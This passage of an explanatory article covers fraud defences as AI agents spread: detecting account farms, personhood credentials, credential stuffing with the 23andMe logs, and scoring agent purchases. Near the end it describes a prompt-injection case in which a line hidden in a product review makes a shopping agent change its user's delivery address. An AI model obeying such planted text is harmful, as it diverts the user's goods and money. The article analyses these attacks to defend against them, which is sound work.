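Network addresses are less helpful on their own. Thomas and colleagues found that sellers of Twitter accounts had used half of their addresses for fewer than ten registrations each. Ordinary users' addresses were similar, with 73% used for fewer than ten. Flagging addresses that open hundreds of accounts catches careless account farmers, but it also catches mobile networks where many customers share an address.

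The researchers had more success with habits of the sellers' software. Their detector worked in three steps:

1. It grouped accounts from the same seller whose names, usernames and email addresses followed one pattern, such as a first name followed by a few random letters.
2. It recorded what the accounts in each group did during and just after sign-up. Scripts skipped many things that people do, such as importing contacts or opening the tutorial, and some finished the form within a second.
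3. It searched a year of Twitter registrations for other accounts with the same name pattern and the same sign-up behaviour.

This found several million accounts, including 95% of those the researchers had bought. Twitter suspended them, and 90% of the accounts in the researchers' next orders no longer worked when delivered. In orders two weeks later, that share had fallen to 54% because sellers had registered new accounts.

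The detector seems to have made very few mistakes. Only 0.08% of the suspended accounts appealed, and Twitter judged 93% of those appeals to be fraudulent too. The researchers therefore put the detector's precision at 99.9942%. But this estimate leaves out wrongly suspended users who didn't appeal, and people who seldom used Twitter may not have bothered.

Agents would weaken some of these clues. An agent can choose varied names, open the tutorial and fill in the form at a believable speed. But it still needs a phone number, and thousands of agents run by one farmer may share a browser setup, a payment card or a delivery address. A site should give more weight to links that are rare among honest customers. For example, forty accounts with one payment card are much more suspicious than forty accounts from one university's network.

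Linking accounts helps because someone running an account farm then has to hide every account. Suppose a site would detect 8% of a farm's accounts individually. If 50 accounts are linked and the site's chances of detecting each are independent, it has about a 98% chance of detecting at least one (1 − 0.92⁵⁰). But linking can also hurt innocent people. If 50 colleagues share an office network and the site wrongly flags 1% of customers, by the same calculation it has a 39% chance of flagging at least one of them. One flagged account is therefore a reason to review the others, but the site needs further evidence before it suspends the whole group.

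Social networks can also examine who knows whom. Farmed accounts can follow one another easily, but real people have little reason to follow them back. A network can give some trust to each account it knows is genuine, then repeatedly pass a share of that trust along every link. Little trust reaches a farm of 1,000 accounts if it has only 20 links to real people.

This method assumes that fake accounts have trouble making friends. An agent that writes friendly, relevant replies for a month may gain real followers for a few cents, and the method would then rate the farm's accounts as more trustworthy. New users who know nobody on the network can also look like a farm's accounts. Most shops have no friendship data, so shared cards, addresses and referral codes are more useful to them.

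### Making a fake account worth less than it costs

Farming accounts is profitable only if an account is worth more to the farmer than it costs. With the shoe shop's $5 voucher, a farmer who pays $10.20 per account would lose $5.20 on each one, while a farmer who pays $0.80 would make $4.20. The shop can raise the cost of an account or reduce what a new account can do.

A shop can make phone verification more expensive for people creating fake accounts by refusing virtual numbers. This also shuts out some honest customers who use internet phone services for privacy or while living abroad. Trend Micro, a security company, suggests comparing the country of the phone number with details such as the account's language and network address. A mismatch alone is weak evidence of a fake account, since migrants and travellers often have one.

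Asking for the same proof again later burdens honest customers less. If sellers control a number for under an hour, a second code sent a week after sign-up should stop many buyers from using the account. Asking customers to confirm their email address again works similarly. Thomas and colleagues received the email password with only 47% of the accounts they bought, so they couldn't have confirmed the address again for the rest. Farmers could respond by keeping numbers for longer, but then they could verify fewer accounts with each one.

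The shop can reserve its extra checks for suspicious sign-ups. GitLab's *Arkose Protect* describes a system that requires up to three stages of identity verification (email, phone and credit card), depending on the risk score. This lets most new users skip the more intrusive checks, but it depends on the risk score being right.

Limits on new accounts reduce what a farmer can earn. Trend Micro warns that criminals quickly turn sign-up bonuses with a cash value into profit. The shop could release its voucher only after a customer has kept a first order past the return date. A limit based on account age alone would do less, because farmers already store accounts for months for almost nothing. Agents also weaken limits based on activity. The best condition is one that costs farmers real money but honest customers nothing extra, such as a purchase they wanted to make anyway.

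Device attestation ties sign-up to a physical phone. A secure chip in the phone helps produce a signed statement that the request comes from a genuine device running unmodified software. If a site can also recognise the phone on later visits, it can limit how many accounts the phone opens. With a limit of three, a $50 used phone adds about $17 to the cost of each account. Farmers can spread this cost over many sites, as they do with SIM cards. Customers with old phones, modified software or only a desktop computer would need another way to sign up. Ana's assistant would too if it ran in a cloud browser, although Ana could open the account herself and let the assistant use it.

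Identity documents are harder to obtain in bulk than phone numbers, but they reveal the customer's identity to the site. Ana might accept that at a bank but refuse it at a shoe shop. If someone steals the document scans a site has stored, its customers are at risk of identity theft. Requiring documents also excludes people who don't have a suitable one. Forged images may get through unless the site checks the document's security chip or an official record.

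### Limiting accounts per person without names

A personhood credential shows that its holder is a distinct real person without revealing which person. In *Personhood credentials* (2024), Adler, Hitzig and colleagues require that an issuer give each person at most one credential and that nobody can trace the holder's activity across sites, even if the issuer and the sites pool their records.

These aims seem to conflict, because a site has to recognise someone who has already registered without knowing who it is. One common design solves this with a secret number on the person's phone:

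1. The issuer checks that Ana is a real person who hasn't enrolled before, perhaps by examining a document or scanning part of her body.
2. Ana's phone creates a secret number, *k*. The issuer adds a scrambled version of *k* to a public list of enrolled people but never sees *k* itself.
3. When Ana joins the shoe shop, her phone combines *k* with the shop's name and runs the result through a one-way function. This gives a pseudonym, *H*(*k*, shop), from which nobody can feasibly work out *k*.
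4. The phone also produces a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces the shop that the pseudonym comes from a secret on the list without revealing which one.
5. The shop checks the proof and looks up the pseudonym in its own records. If the pseudonym is new, Ana can open an account. If not, she already has one.

Ana would get the same pseudonym every time she tried to join the shop, so she couldn't open a second account there. She would get a different pseudonym at a bookshop, and the two shops couldn't link the pseudonyms. They might still recognise her by her card or delivery address, which the credential doesn't hide.

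A site that wants to allow several accounts per person can add a counter to the calculation, which gives each person a fixed number of pseudonyms. If the site accepts more than one issuer, the limit grows:

- most accounts possible = people enrolled × accounts allowed per credential × issuers accepted

The formula assumes that everyone enrols with every issuer. A determined person could therefore open three accounts on a site that accepts three issuers and allows one account per credential. That is still far fewer than an account farmer can open with phone numbers.

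World ID is the best-known system of this kind. At its strictest level, a device called the Orb photographs a person's irises, and the system checks that nobody with the same irises has already enrolled.

### Lending, sale, coercion and exclusion

The credential can be used to count people, but not to check whether they act for themselves. An account farmer could pay someone to enrol and hand over the phone, or to pass the check whenever a site requires it. Something similar has happened with phone verification. Iatskiv and colleagues suspected that many short-lived numbers from India and Indonesia came from farms where people passed checks for a living. If a credential were worth a few dollars to a farmer, it would tempt people who earn that much in a day.

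Suppose an account farmer pays $20 for each credential. Opening 10,000 accounts on one site would require credentials from 10,000 people and cost $200,000, compared with $1,000 for phone numbers at 10 cents each. If the farmer used each credential on 100 sites, the cost would fall to 20 cents per account. Personhood credentials therefore work well against someone who wants many accounts on one site, but less well against someone who wants a few accounts on each of many sites.

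The credential also makes bans harder to evade. A farmer who loses an account can buy another phone number, but a person whose pseudonym is banned can't get another pseudonym for that site. This makes account farming much more expensive, but it also makes a mistaken ban much worse, so a site needs a good appeals process before it relies on the credential.

Coerced enrolment is harder to prevent than the sale of credentials. An employer, a relative or a trafficker could force someone to enrol and then keep the phone. Requiring a fresh face or iris scan for each sign-up stops people from using a stolen phone to open accounts, but a captor can still force the victim to be scanned. The issuer can let people cancel a credential and enrol again, which helps victims who get free and makes stealing or buying credentials riskier, since the original holder could cancel them. However, the new credential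 must not let the person open a second account on every site, and it is difficult to prevent that without linking their old pseudonyms to their new ones.

Some people can't or won't enrol. They may have no documents, live far from an enrolment site, or distrust a company that scans their eyes. The system can also reject an honest newcomer by mistake. If it compares each newcomer with everyone already enrolled, then:

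- chance of a false match ≈ people enrolled × chance of a false match per comparison

A biometric check has to become more accurate as enrolment grows, because each newcomer is compared with everyone on the list. In a hypothetical system with 10 million people enrolled and one false match per billion comparisons, about 1% of newcomers would be wrongly matched with someone already enrolled. A site should offer another way to sign up, such as a deposit or a slower manual review. This alternative must cost a farmer about as much as a credential, or the farmer will use it instead.

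### Reddit's check, and accounts handed to agents

A large site can use such checks sparingly. According to Novaknown, Reddit introduced human verification on 25 March 2026 only for accounts that it already suspects of being bots, for example because they post unusually fast. The owner can respond with a passkey (a login credential stored on a device), Apple's Face ID or World ID. Reddit may ask for a government ID where the law requires it.

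This spares most users, but the options differ in what they prove. A passkey or Face ID can show that somebody unlocked a device, but one person can unlock the same phone for many accounts. World ID could limit each person to one account if Reddit refused to accept the same person's pseudonym twice. Reddit's stated aim is only to confirm that a person is behind an account, without learning who it is.

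Seven months after the check began, sellers were still advertising new Reddit accounts for 9.3 cents each. Opening an account therefore remained cheap, which makes sense because Reddit doesn't check new accounts until something makes it suspicious. Without an earlier price from the same seller, we can't tell whether the check had any effect.

Even a perfect check at sign-up doesn't verify who uses the account afterwards. Reddit allows people to write posts with AI. Novaknown points out that researchers who secretly ran AI personas on the site could have passed the check, because each account had a person behind it. Ana could prove her personhood to the shoe shop and then leave all her shopping to her assistant.

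Adler and colleagues propose using personhood credentials to show that an agent acts for a real person. The limit on accounts still holds when the holder delegates, which is an advantage for a shop that welcomes agents. Ana and her assistant share one account and one voucher. The credential can't limit how much the assistant does with that account, so a site that relies on people getting tired also has to limit how many reviews or refund claims one account can submit.

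## Protecting logins from stolen passwords

A thief who signs in with someone else's password gets an account that has already passed every sign-up check, along with the owner's saved card and address. The thief often doesn't have to guess the password, because another site has leaked it.

### From a breach to a takeover

Credential stuffing usually runs as follows:

1. An attacker steals a list of usernames and passwords from one site. Malware on people's computers and fake login pages supply more.
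2. The attacker, or somebody who buys the list, runs a script that submits each pair to the login page of another site, such as the shoe shop.
3. Most pairs fail, because the person has no account at the shop or uses a different password there. A few work.
4. The attacker uses the accounts that opened to order goods or copy personal data, or sells them.

The hit rate is the share of pairs that work. At a hit rate of 0.5%, a list of a million pairs opens 5,000 accounts.

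Wang and Reiter (2019), in *Detecting Stuffing of a User's Credentials at Her Own Accounts*, cite Akamai's estimate of 30 billion credential-stuffing attempts in 2018. They warn that companies selling defences may exaggerate such figures, but say they know of no more objective source.

### Why rate limits miss it

The standard defence against repeated login attempts is a rate limit, which many sites build as a token bucket. Each network address gets a bucket that holds up to *B* tokens and regains *r* tokens an hour. A failed login uses up one token, and the site refuses further attempts while the bucket is empty. So:

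- most failed logins from one address in *t* hours = *B* + *rt*

Suppose the shop allows five failures an hour (*B* = 5 and *r* = 5), and an attacker has a million stolen pairs, nearly all of which will fail. The attack would take about 200,000 hours, or almost 23 years, from one address. It would take only four hours from 50,000 residential proxies, because each address has to try only 20 pairs, or three hours if every bucket starts full.

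The shop can keep a second bucket for each account, which works well against guessing. Someone trying a thousand common passwords on Ana's account would need more than a week. But credential stuffing tries each account once, so the per-account limit never triggers.

A stricter limit per address helps only a little. If each address were allowed one failed login an hour, the attack would still finish within a day, and in an office sharing one address, two people mistyping their passwords would lock out everyone else.

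### What the logs showed at 23andMe

The 2023 attack on 23andMe, a DNA-testing company, took place before the public had AI agents that could use a browser. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), later fined the company £2.31 million. The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) gives the attacker's logins in unusual detail:

| Period in 2023 | Failed logins | Successful logins | Success rate |
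|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 May | 183,380 | 9,974 | 5.2% |
| 12–18 September | 89,762 | 4,500 | 4.8% |
| 1 May–18 September, total | 273,465 | 14,601 | 5.1% |

The success rate is ten times the 0.5% in the example, though some of the successful logins may have been repeat visits to the same account.

23andMe's rate limits counted logins from each IP address, and the attacker rotated through thousands of addresses. The failed logins in May came from 4,156 addresses, an average of about 44 failures per address over 16 days, or fewer than three a day.

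The attack was visible in the site-wide login success rate, which fell from its usual level of about 80% to about 70% at the peak. If 95% of the attacker's attempts failed, the attacker was making about 13% of all login attempts at that point. 23andMe's alerts missed it, and the ICO criticises the company for setting alert thresholds by hand, which let them go out of date.

The login failure rate is a less useful signal on bigger sites. With ten times as many customers, the same attack would have raised it only from 20% to about 21%. Analysts therefore need to look at narrower groups of logins. 23andMe's customers normally reached the login form from its main page, and their browsers reported that page as the referrer. Investigators later found a large group of logins with no referrer. An alert on that group's failures would have shown the attack much more clearly, at least until the attacker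 noticed and began supplying a referrer.

The company also had more obvious warnings. On 6 July, more than a million successful logins, most of them to one account, took the site down. Because these logins succeeded, a limit on failed attempts can't catch them, but a limit on how often one account signs in could. Later that month, the attacker tried to transfer about 400 customers' profiles to other accounts. In August, someone wrote to the company claiming to have data on 10 million customers. The response team noted that a posted screenshot matched genuine 23andMe pages, but closed the case as an apparent hoax. According to the ICO's *23andMe fined for failing to protect UK users genetic data* (2025), a full investigation began only in October, after an employee found the data for sale on Reddit.

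By then the attacker had entered 611 UK accounts but had seen data on 155,592 UK customers. A feature called DNA Relatives shows customers the profiles of people they are related to, so each stolen account exposed many other people's profiles. A site should base its login protection on all the data an account can access, which may be far more than its owner's.

None of the accounts the attacker entered used multi-factor authentication (MFA), which asks for a second proof such as a code, or single sign-on through Google or Apple. The ICO treats this as clear evidence that both work. Single sign-on prevents this attack nearly by design, since a password stolen elsewhere doesn't work at 23andMe if the customer signs in through Google. The evidence for MFA is weaker because only 0.2% of customers had turned it on. Chance alone would have put only about 30 of the 14,601 successful logins in their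 accounts, and people who turn on MFA are probably less likely to reuse passwords.

### Would an agent make the attack cheaper?

Push Security, which sells protection against account takeover, argued in early 2025 that agents would transform credential stuffing. OpenAI had just released a preview of Operator, an agent that uses a web browser. Login pages differ between sites and change from time to time, so attackers have to write and maintain a separate script for each site. They therefore try most stolen passwords on only a few valuable sites. An agent can read a login page it has never seen, so one instruction could cover a thousand sites. It could also collect whatever the account holds after logging in.

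CISO Platform's *cside Research Reveals AI Agent Attackers Use Stealth Browsers* makes the same claim more strongly, saying that agents have removed the barrier of scripting "entirely". Push Security was more careful, acknowledging that other automation tools could already do all of this and that cost and the agents' safety controls might be obstacles. Operator, for instance, was trained to hand logins and CAPTCHAs back to its user, though Push Security expected open models without such controls to follow.

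Cost turns out to be a serious obstacle on a large site, because most attempts fail and the attacker pays for all of them:

- cost per hit = cost per try ÷ hit rate

Assume a login attempt costs $0.0002 with a script and $0.02 with an agent. If 0.5% of attempts succeed, each success costs $0.04 with the script and $4 with the agent. Even if the agent's price fell by 90%, each success would still cost $0.40. Requiring a CAPTCHA on every attempt would favour the agent only if it solved the puzzle for less than a human solver charges.

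But this leaves out the cost of writing the script, which is the heart of Push Security's argument. Suppose a script costs $200 per site to write and maintain:

| Attack | Cost per hit with scripts | Cost per hit with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 tries on one large site | $0.08 | $4 |
| 500 tries on each of 1,000 small sites | $80 | $4 |

On these numbers, the agent is cheaper than a script for any site where the attacker has fewer than about 10,000 pairs to try. Push Security is therefore right about small sites. Until now they have had some protection because attackers didn't find it worthwhile to write a script for them, but they shouldn't rely on that any longer.

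The agent's advantage may not last even on the small sites. Attackers can share scripts or have a language model write one. If that cut the cost of a script to $5, a hit on these sites would cost about $2 with scripts, half the price of using an agent. AI would still have made the attack cheaper, but an ordinary scripted bot would be making the login attempts.

Agents also make sense for attackers once they are logged in, because they then pay only for the accounts they got into. If it cost 20 cents for an agent to search an account and find something worth taking, an attacker who used a script to log in and an agent to search would pay 24 cents for each account they got into. Using the agent for both steps would cost $4.20.

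HUMAN Security's *2026 State of AI Traffic and Cyberthreat Benchmark* (2026) reports that attempts to compromise accounts after login more than quadrupled, to an average of 402,000 per organisation. Scripts can also make such attempts, so the rise is consistent with the prediction but doesn't show that agents caused it.

Agents may also increase the number of stolen logins. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes an attacker who used several agents working together to compromise thousands of third-party credentials. Credentials can include the keys that programs use as well as customers' passwords, so the effect on a shop is hard to judge.

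### An impostor in October and a library in spring

Two cases from Cequence are easy to mistake for proof that agents now do the stuffing.

Over one week in October 2026, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a widely used consumer agent. According to Pogorelec, every visit went to the sign-in page and resulted in an error. The total was about one and a half times the number of genuine agent visits Cequence counted across five industries that week.

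The visits came from a credential stuffing operation posing as the agent, so the case shows that attackers imitate agents but is not evidence that they use them. If each visit tried one username and password, a hit rate of 0.5% would have opened about 2,000 accounts. The visits produced only errors, which suggests that the marketplace rejected the requests before checking the passwords, or that none of the logins on the list worked there.

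In the other, larger case, Cequence blocked 3.51 million login attempts in 31 days at a consumer technology company, with a peak of 241,000 in one day. About 82% of this traffic scored below 50 on a scale of how bot-like it looked, too low to trigger ordinary bot detection. *What the Rest of the Industry Isn't Telling You* (Siefker, 2026) described the case in April, before Pogorelec's article appeared in November.

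*When AI Agents Become Bots* (Harrell, 2026) traces these logins to a free software library, not to password thieves. The library let AI assistants and home-automation tools sign in for the account's real owner and fetch the owner's data, including health and fitness records. It sent the password straight to the login system that the company's mobile app used, without opening a browser, so checks that run inside a web page had nothing to examine. Cequence made 3.09 million of the blocks because the traffic handled cookies, the small files a site stores in a browser, differently from a human session.

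Harrell and Siefker, who both work for Cequence, call this an attack. Harrell argues that unauthorised access at machine speed is a bot attack whatever the intent, because it uses up the company's server capacity and exposes sensitive data. That is a fair reason to refuse the traffic. But Siefker's claim that the defence disrupted no legitimate customers is hard to accept, because by Siefker's own account real customers were behind the assistants. They had given their own passwords to tools they had chosen, and the tools stopped working. Whether the 3.51 million blocks were correct or included a great many false positives depends on whether the company was right to forbid the tools.

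The assistants also used a script for the login step itself, calling the library instead of reading the page and typing. They presumably did this because it was cheaper and more reliable, so the arithmetic above seems to apply even to legitimate agents.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) takes a similar view of AI-assisted attacks. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that on 24 November the agency described a marked rise in these attacks since September, driven by freely available hacking software and cheap models. But the agency said that none of the weaknesses involved were "new or novel", and that the tools gave attackers no capability they would typically have lacked. The warning covers AI-driven hacking broadly and gives no separate figure for credential stuffing. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects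 AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency but probably not to change their goals.

### When the owner sends an agent

Legitimate agents disrupt login checks in a different way, by making an account's real owner look like a thief. They are still rare. Packer (2026), in *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)*, found that agents browsing for a person made up 0.2% of 9.8 million visitors in 30 days, or about 0.35% excluding other bots. Packer sells agent detection, so a higher figure would be better for sales. However, agents may be more common at login than elsewhere, and Lagonsin reports that Arkose found them on login pages in every industry it measured.

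The simplest way for Ana to let her assistant in is to give it her password. The shop then can't tell from the password whether Ana shared it or someone stole it, and Ana can't withdraw her permission without changing the password. The assistant's operator also holds passwords for many customers and many sites. If someone stole them, a far larger share would work than in any ordinary leak, because each username and password is stored with the name of the site where it works.

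An assistant in a cloud browser also logs in from a device the shop has never seen, perhaps in California while Ana is signed in at home in Leeds, which looks like impossible travel. If the shop emails Ana about a new device every time, she will soon stop reading the emails and may miss the one about a thief.

A second factor doesn't always show that the owner is present. At the telecom carrier described earlier, the agent traffic both signed in and completed MFA. Ana may have read a code out to her assistant, or the assistant may be able to find it in her email. 23andMe now requires an emailed code from customers who don't use single sign-on. That stops a thief who has only the password, but an assistant with access to the customer's mailbox can enter the code without the customer doing anything.

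A limit on failed logins per address can also lock out legitimate assistants that share addresses. Suppose 50,000 of the shop's customers use assistants that connect through the same 100 cloud addresses, and each assistant signs in once a day, for a total of about 2,080 attempts an hour. If a fifth of them fail, as in normal times at 23andMe, each address produces about four failures an hour, just under the shop's limit of five. In an hour twice as busy as the average, the shop would start to lock the assistants out. Assistants don't mistype, so they should fail less often than people, but one that keeps retrying an old password could use up the limit for hundreds of other customers. If the assistants' operator signs its requests, the shop can give it a separate limit.

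An agent in Ana's own browser may not need to log in. Push Security points out that such an agent can use every account its user is already signed in to, and any others whose login details the password manager fills in automatically. Login checks then don't limit what the agent does, so the shop has to protect the actions themselves.

### Comparing the responses

| Response | Effect on a thief with Ana's password | Effect on Ana's assistant |
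|---|---|---|
| Breached-password check | The password stops working if the leak is known | None, once Ana has given it the new password |
| Passkey instead of a password | There is no password to try | Ana has to approve the login |
| Separate access for agents | No direct effect, but fewer companies hold the password | It gets in with limited powers that Ana can cancel |
| Step-up verification | The thief gets stuck at the risky action | It waits for Ana at the risky action |

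A breached-password check compares each customer's password with lists of leaked ones and asks for a new password if it finds a match. Its effectiveness depends heavily on the size of the list. At the time of the attack, 23andMe compared passwords with only 20,000 entries from a public collection of about 500 million. It now uses the whole collection, which has grown to nearly a billion. It also checks at every sign-in as well as at registration, because a password can leak after the customer has chosen it.

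If the check removed four fifths of the working pairs on an attacker's list, the hit rate would fall from 0.5% to 0.1%, and each hit on a large site would cost the attacker 20 cents instead of 4. Customers with safe passwords would notice nothing. But the check can't find stolen passwords until the breach becomes known, and Wang and Reiter cite an industry estimate that this took an average of 15 months.

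Passkeys replace the shared secret with a key pair, like the one a signed agent uses. When Ana unlocks her phone to log in, the phone uses a private key that the shop never sees to sign a new random message from the shop. An attacker who obtained the shop's public keys couldn't use them to log in to other sites. Most of the benefit is lost if the shop still accepts Ana's old password, because the attacker will use that instead.

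Optional MFA protects few customers because few turn it on. Only 0.2% of 23andMe's customers did, and Wang and Reiter cite a finding that fewer than 3.1% of people turned on two-factor authentication even after someone had hijacked their account. 23andMe said it had kept MFA optional because its customers tended to be older and less confident with technology. The ICO was unconvinced, partly because it saw no evidence that the company had surveyed customers or run a trial. A shop with the same worry could test a mandatory check on a small group and count how many people get stuck.

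Separate access for agents lets Ana delegate without sharing her password:

1. The assistant sends Ana to a page on the shop's own site.
2. Ana signs in herself, with a passkey if she has one.
3. The shop shows what the assistant is asking for, such as permission to see past orders and to reorder up to $100 of goods to her saved address.
4. Ana agrees, and the shop gives the assistant a token, a long random code that carries only those permissions and expires after, say, 30 days.
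5. The assistant presents the token on later visits. Ana can cancel it from her account page, and her password stays the same.

A stolen token does much less damage than a stolen password, because it works at only one shop and can't change the account's email address. The shop can also see which actions an agent took and which Ana took herself. But the shop has to build and maintain the token system, and operators have to support it. That may not be worthwhile yet for a small shop with few agent visits. The company in the 3.51 million case is a much better candidate, since its customers wanted automated access so much that they gave their passwords to an unofficial library.

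Sites can also pool what they see, which would help most against the thinly spread attacks that agents make practical. In Wang and Reiter's design, each site keeps a protected list of passwords used in suspicious attempts to log in to Ana's account. When the shoe shop receives a suspicious login with the correct password, it checks whether that password is on the lists at other sites where Ana has accounts. If enough of them have it, the shop treats the login as credential stuffing. A cryptographic protocol keeps the other sites from learning the password or the result of the check.

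Wang and Reiter tested the design with mathematical models of attackers and forgetful users, because they knew of no data on how real people log in across many sites. In this system, an assistant that tried Ana's three usual passwords at several shops from an unfamiliar cloud browser would look a lot like an attacker.

Step-up verification at login burdens many honest customers because their logins often look unusual. Wang and Reiter cite tests of a system that flags unusual logins, tuned to wrongly flag 10% of legitimate ones. It caught 99% of attackers who logged in from the owner's country, but only 74% of those who also copied the name and version of the owner's browser. At those rates, between 50 and 1,300 of the 5,000 working pairs in the example would get past unchallenged. A million honest logins would trigger 100,000 extra checks. If 12% of customers failed theirs, a rate Wang and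 Reiter use in a rough estimate, 12,000 honest logins would fail.

Agents hardly affect that total so far. If one login in 500 came from a legitimate agent and the system flagged every one of those logins, agents would account for 2,000 of the 100,000 false alarms. Using the check only for risky actions would interrupt both agents and people less often. Cequence recommends the check for payments, new payees and changes to who controls an account.

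Downloads of sensitive data belong on that list too. 23andMe now asks for the customer's date of birth before a download of raw genetic data, allows three wrong answers, and waits 48 hours before telling the customer that the file is ready. A date of birth is a weak secret because a relative or an assistant may well know it. The delay is more useful, provided the site also alerts the customer when the request arrives, because the customer then has two days to stop a download that somebody else requested.

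## Screening purchases made by agents

A valid login identifies the account used for an order. It doesn't show whether the card is stolen or whether the account's owner wanted the order, so the shop screens the payment separately.

Agents already place orders. *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026) reports that shopping was the most common use of Meta's Muse, according to the company's third-quarter results, with purchases averaging more than $200.

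### How a payment gets its score

The shop, or a payment provider working for it, usually scores an online card order for fraud risk at checkout, and the bank that issued the card scores the payment when the shop requests the money. The shop sees the device, the visit and its own past sales. The bank sees purchases made with the card at all shops, but little of what happened on this shop's site.

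Both use models that learn from past orders. An input raises an order's score if it was more common among past orders that turned out to be fraudulent than among the rest. The score is an estimate of the chance that the order is fraudulent.

| Input | What it normally suggests | When Ana's assistant buys |
|---|---|---|
| Device | A phone Ana has used before is reassuring | Unchanged in her own browser, but unfamiliar if the assistant runs in the cloud |
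| Account history | Years of orders without disputes are reassuring | Unchanged if the assistant signs in as Ana, missing if it checks out as a guest |
| Address match | Delivery to the card's billing address is reassuring | Unchanged |
| Speed of purchases | Many orders from one device or network address suggest stolen cards | Many customers' assistants may share one address |
| Behaviour at checkout | Browsing and hesitating suggest an ordinary shopper | The agent's behaviour, or none if it opens no pages |

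Guerrieri (2025) writes in *Agentic AI is Changing the Fabric of the Internet* that a person booking a flight might visit three travel sites, skim reviews and switch between tabs, while an assistant could query several sites' APIs at once and book the cheapest fare without viewing a page. Guerrieri, who runs marketing at DataDome, also describes agents as keeping no session, so each request seems to come from a new visitor. That description fits a simple price checker better than an agent in Ana's browser, which keeps her cookies and cart.

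The inputs that survive best describe Ana and her past orders. The ones that change describe the visit.

### Chargebacks and the decline rule

If a cardholder finds a payment they didn't make, they can dispute it with their bank. The bank then takes the money back from the shop, which is called a chargeback. The shop can contest it with evidence such as a delivery record. But if somebody used a stolen card online, the shop usually loses the goods and the payment, and also pays a fee. The main exception is that the bank usually bears the loss if it verified the cardholder itself for that payment, for instance through its app.

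Suppose a pair of shoes sells for $100 and costs the shop $90. A good order earns $10. A fraudulent one costs $110, made up of the $90 shoes and a $20 fee. If the chance of fraud is *p*, then:

- expected profit from accepting = $10 × (1 − *p*) − $110 × *p*

This is zero when *p* = 10 ÷ 120, or 8.3%, so the shop should decline any order with a higher chance of fraud. The threshold depends heavily on the profit margin. If the same shoes cost the shop only $60, a good order would earn $40, a fraudulent one would cost $80, and the threshold would be 33%.

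PYMNTS's *Nine Out of Ten Firms Struggle to Manage Bot Traffic* (2026) gives a false positive rate of 2.7% for digital transactions at firms with $50 million to $250 million in revenue. At that rate, a shop would wrongly decline 2,700 of 100,000 honest orders. If it lost all those sales, it would lose $27,000 in profit, about as much as 245 fraudulent orders would cost it. The rate comes from a survey of managers that PYMNTS produced with a company that sells identity checks.

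### When honest agents score like thieves

Take 10,000 orders, of which 100 are fraudulent. Before agents arrive, 60 of the fraudulent orders and 99 of the 9,900 honest ones come from an unfamiliar device after hardly any browsing. Call these orders machine-like. Then 1,000 of the honest customers start using assistants whose orders all look machine-like, and later every fraudster does the same. The numbers are invented, but they show how quickly the right decision can change:

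| Machine-like orders | Before agents | Honest customers use agents | Every fraudster does too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 99 | 1,089 | 1,089 |
| Fraudulent | 60 | 60 | 100 |
| Share that is fraudulent | 38% | 5.2% | 8.4% |
| Profit from accepting them all | −$5,610 | $4,290 | −$110 |

Before honest customers start using agents, the shop is right to decline every order in the group. Once they do, the group's fraud rate falls below 8.3%. A model trained on the old orders still scores the group at 38%, so the shop turns away 1,089 good customers to stop 60 thieves.

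The shop can retrain the model, but declined orders never produce chargebacks, so the shop can't learn from them which customers were honest. To find out, it can accept a small random sample of the orders the model would decline. Accepting 100 of them would lose the shop about $3,500 if the old score were right, or make it about $370 if the new fraud rate were right. Chargebacks can arrive months after a purchase, so the shop has to wait before it trusts the result.

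Accepting every machine-like order won't work for long either, because it gives fraudsters a reason to use agents, and the last column shows the profit disappearing. The shop does better if it splits the group using an input that agents haven't changed. Suppose 90% of the honest machine-like orders go to an address the account has used before, but only 5% of the fraudulent ones do. With 60 fraudulent orders in the group, about 980 honest orders and 3 fraudulent ones would go to known addresses. Accepting only those would earn about $9,470, more than twice the profit from accepting everything. Of the other 166 orders, 34% would be fraudulent, so the shop should ask the account's owner to confirm them.

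Some fraudulent orders will also get better scores. A thief who places hundreds of orders has little time to browse, so fraud models learned to treat a long visit as a good sign. An agent can produce such a visit for a few cents by comparing sizes and reading reviews before it uses the stolen card.

### Card testing

In card testing, a thief makes small purchases with stolen card numbers to find out which cards still work, then uses or sells those. The shop may pay a fee for each attempt and receives chargebacks for the purchases that succeed. Banks may also start declining payments from its honest customers if too many of its payments fail.

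To catch card testers, who try stolen card numbers to see which ones work, shops usually look for many attempts in a short time from one device or network address. Cloud agents make that count less useful, because 500 customers' assistants behind one address can look like a card tester, and a real tester can hide among them. The number of different cards per account is a better guide, since a legitimate customer's assistant needs one or two cards and a tester needs hundreds. A tester can spread the cards over many fake accounts, but the agent's operator may still notice one user trying forty cards at twenty shops.

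Agents are an expensive way to test stolen cards because, as with stolen passwords, most attempts fail. If one card in ten works, then at the prices per attempt assumed for passwords, each working card costs the thief a fifth of a cent with a script and 20 cents with an agent. An agent is worth using only where the checkout stops scripts and a working card is worth more than 20 cents. Small shops whose main protection is a bot filter are therefore likely to be the first to see agents testing cards.

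That is a forecast. The Arkose Labs data that linked no Muse or Instinct session to an attack covered checkouts too.

### Three purchases that look alike

Suppose the shop receives three orders for trail shoes, all from the same agent product running in the cloud. A thief sent one agent, Ana sent another, and her friend Ben sent the third, which an outsider redirected before it placed the order.

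| | The thief's agent | Ana's agent | Ben's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wanted this order | The thief | Ana | The outsider |
| Account | New, or stolen | Ana's | Ben's |
| Card | Stolen | Ana's | Ben's |
| Useful clue | A card or address new to the account | Usual address and price | A new address or unusual goods |

The browser, network address and checkout speed may be identical in all three cases. The operator's signature, if there is one, would be valid each time.

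Device and login checks can catch a thief, but they pass Ben's order because everything they examine is genuine. Ben signed in himself, perhaps with a passkey, and sent the agent. The attack happened later, when the agent read a line that an outsider had hidden in a product review and changed the delivery address. This is called prompt injection, and it works because a language model receives its user's request and the text of a web page as one stream of words and can't always tell which parts to obey.

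A shop can unknowingly host this attack on its own pages. It should remove invisible text from reviews and other customer posts, and have the account's owner confirm any new delivery address. The request should go somewhere the agent can't answer for Ben, which rules out an inbox it can read.

A fake shop can attract agents looking for the lowest price without using hidden instructions, just by offering $100 shoes for $40. The real shoe shop never receives the order. Ben's bank sees correct card details and a modest payment to a seller it may not know, as it does with many honest purchases.

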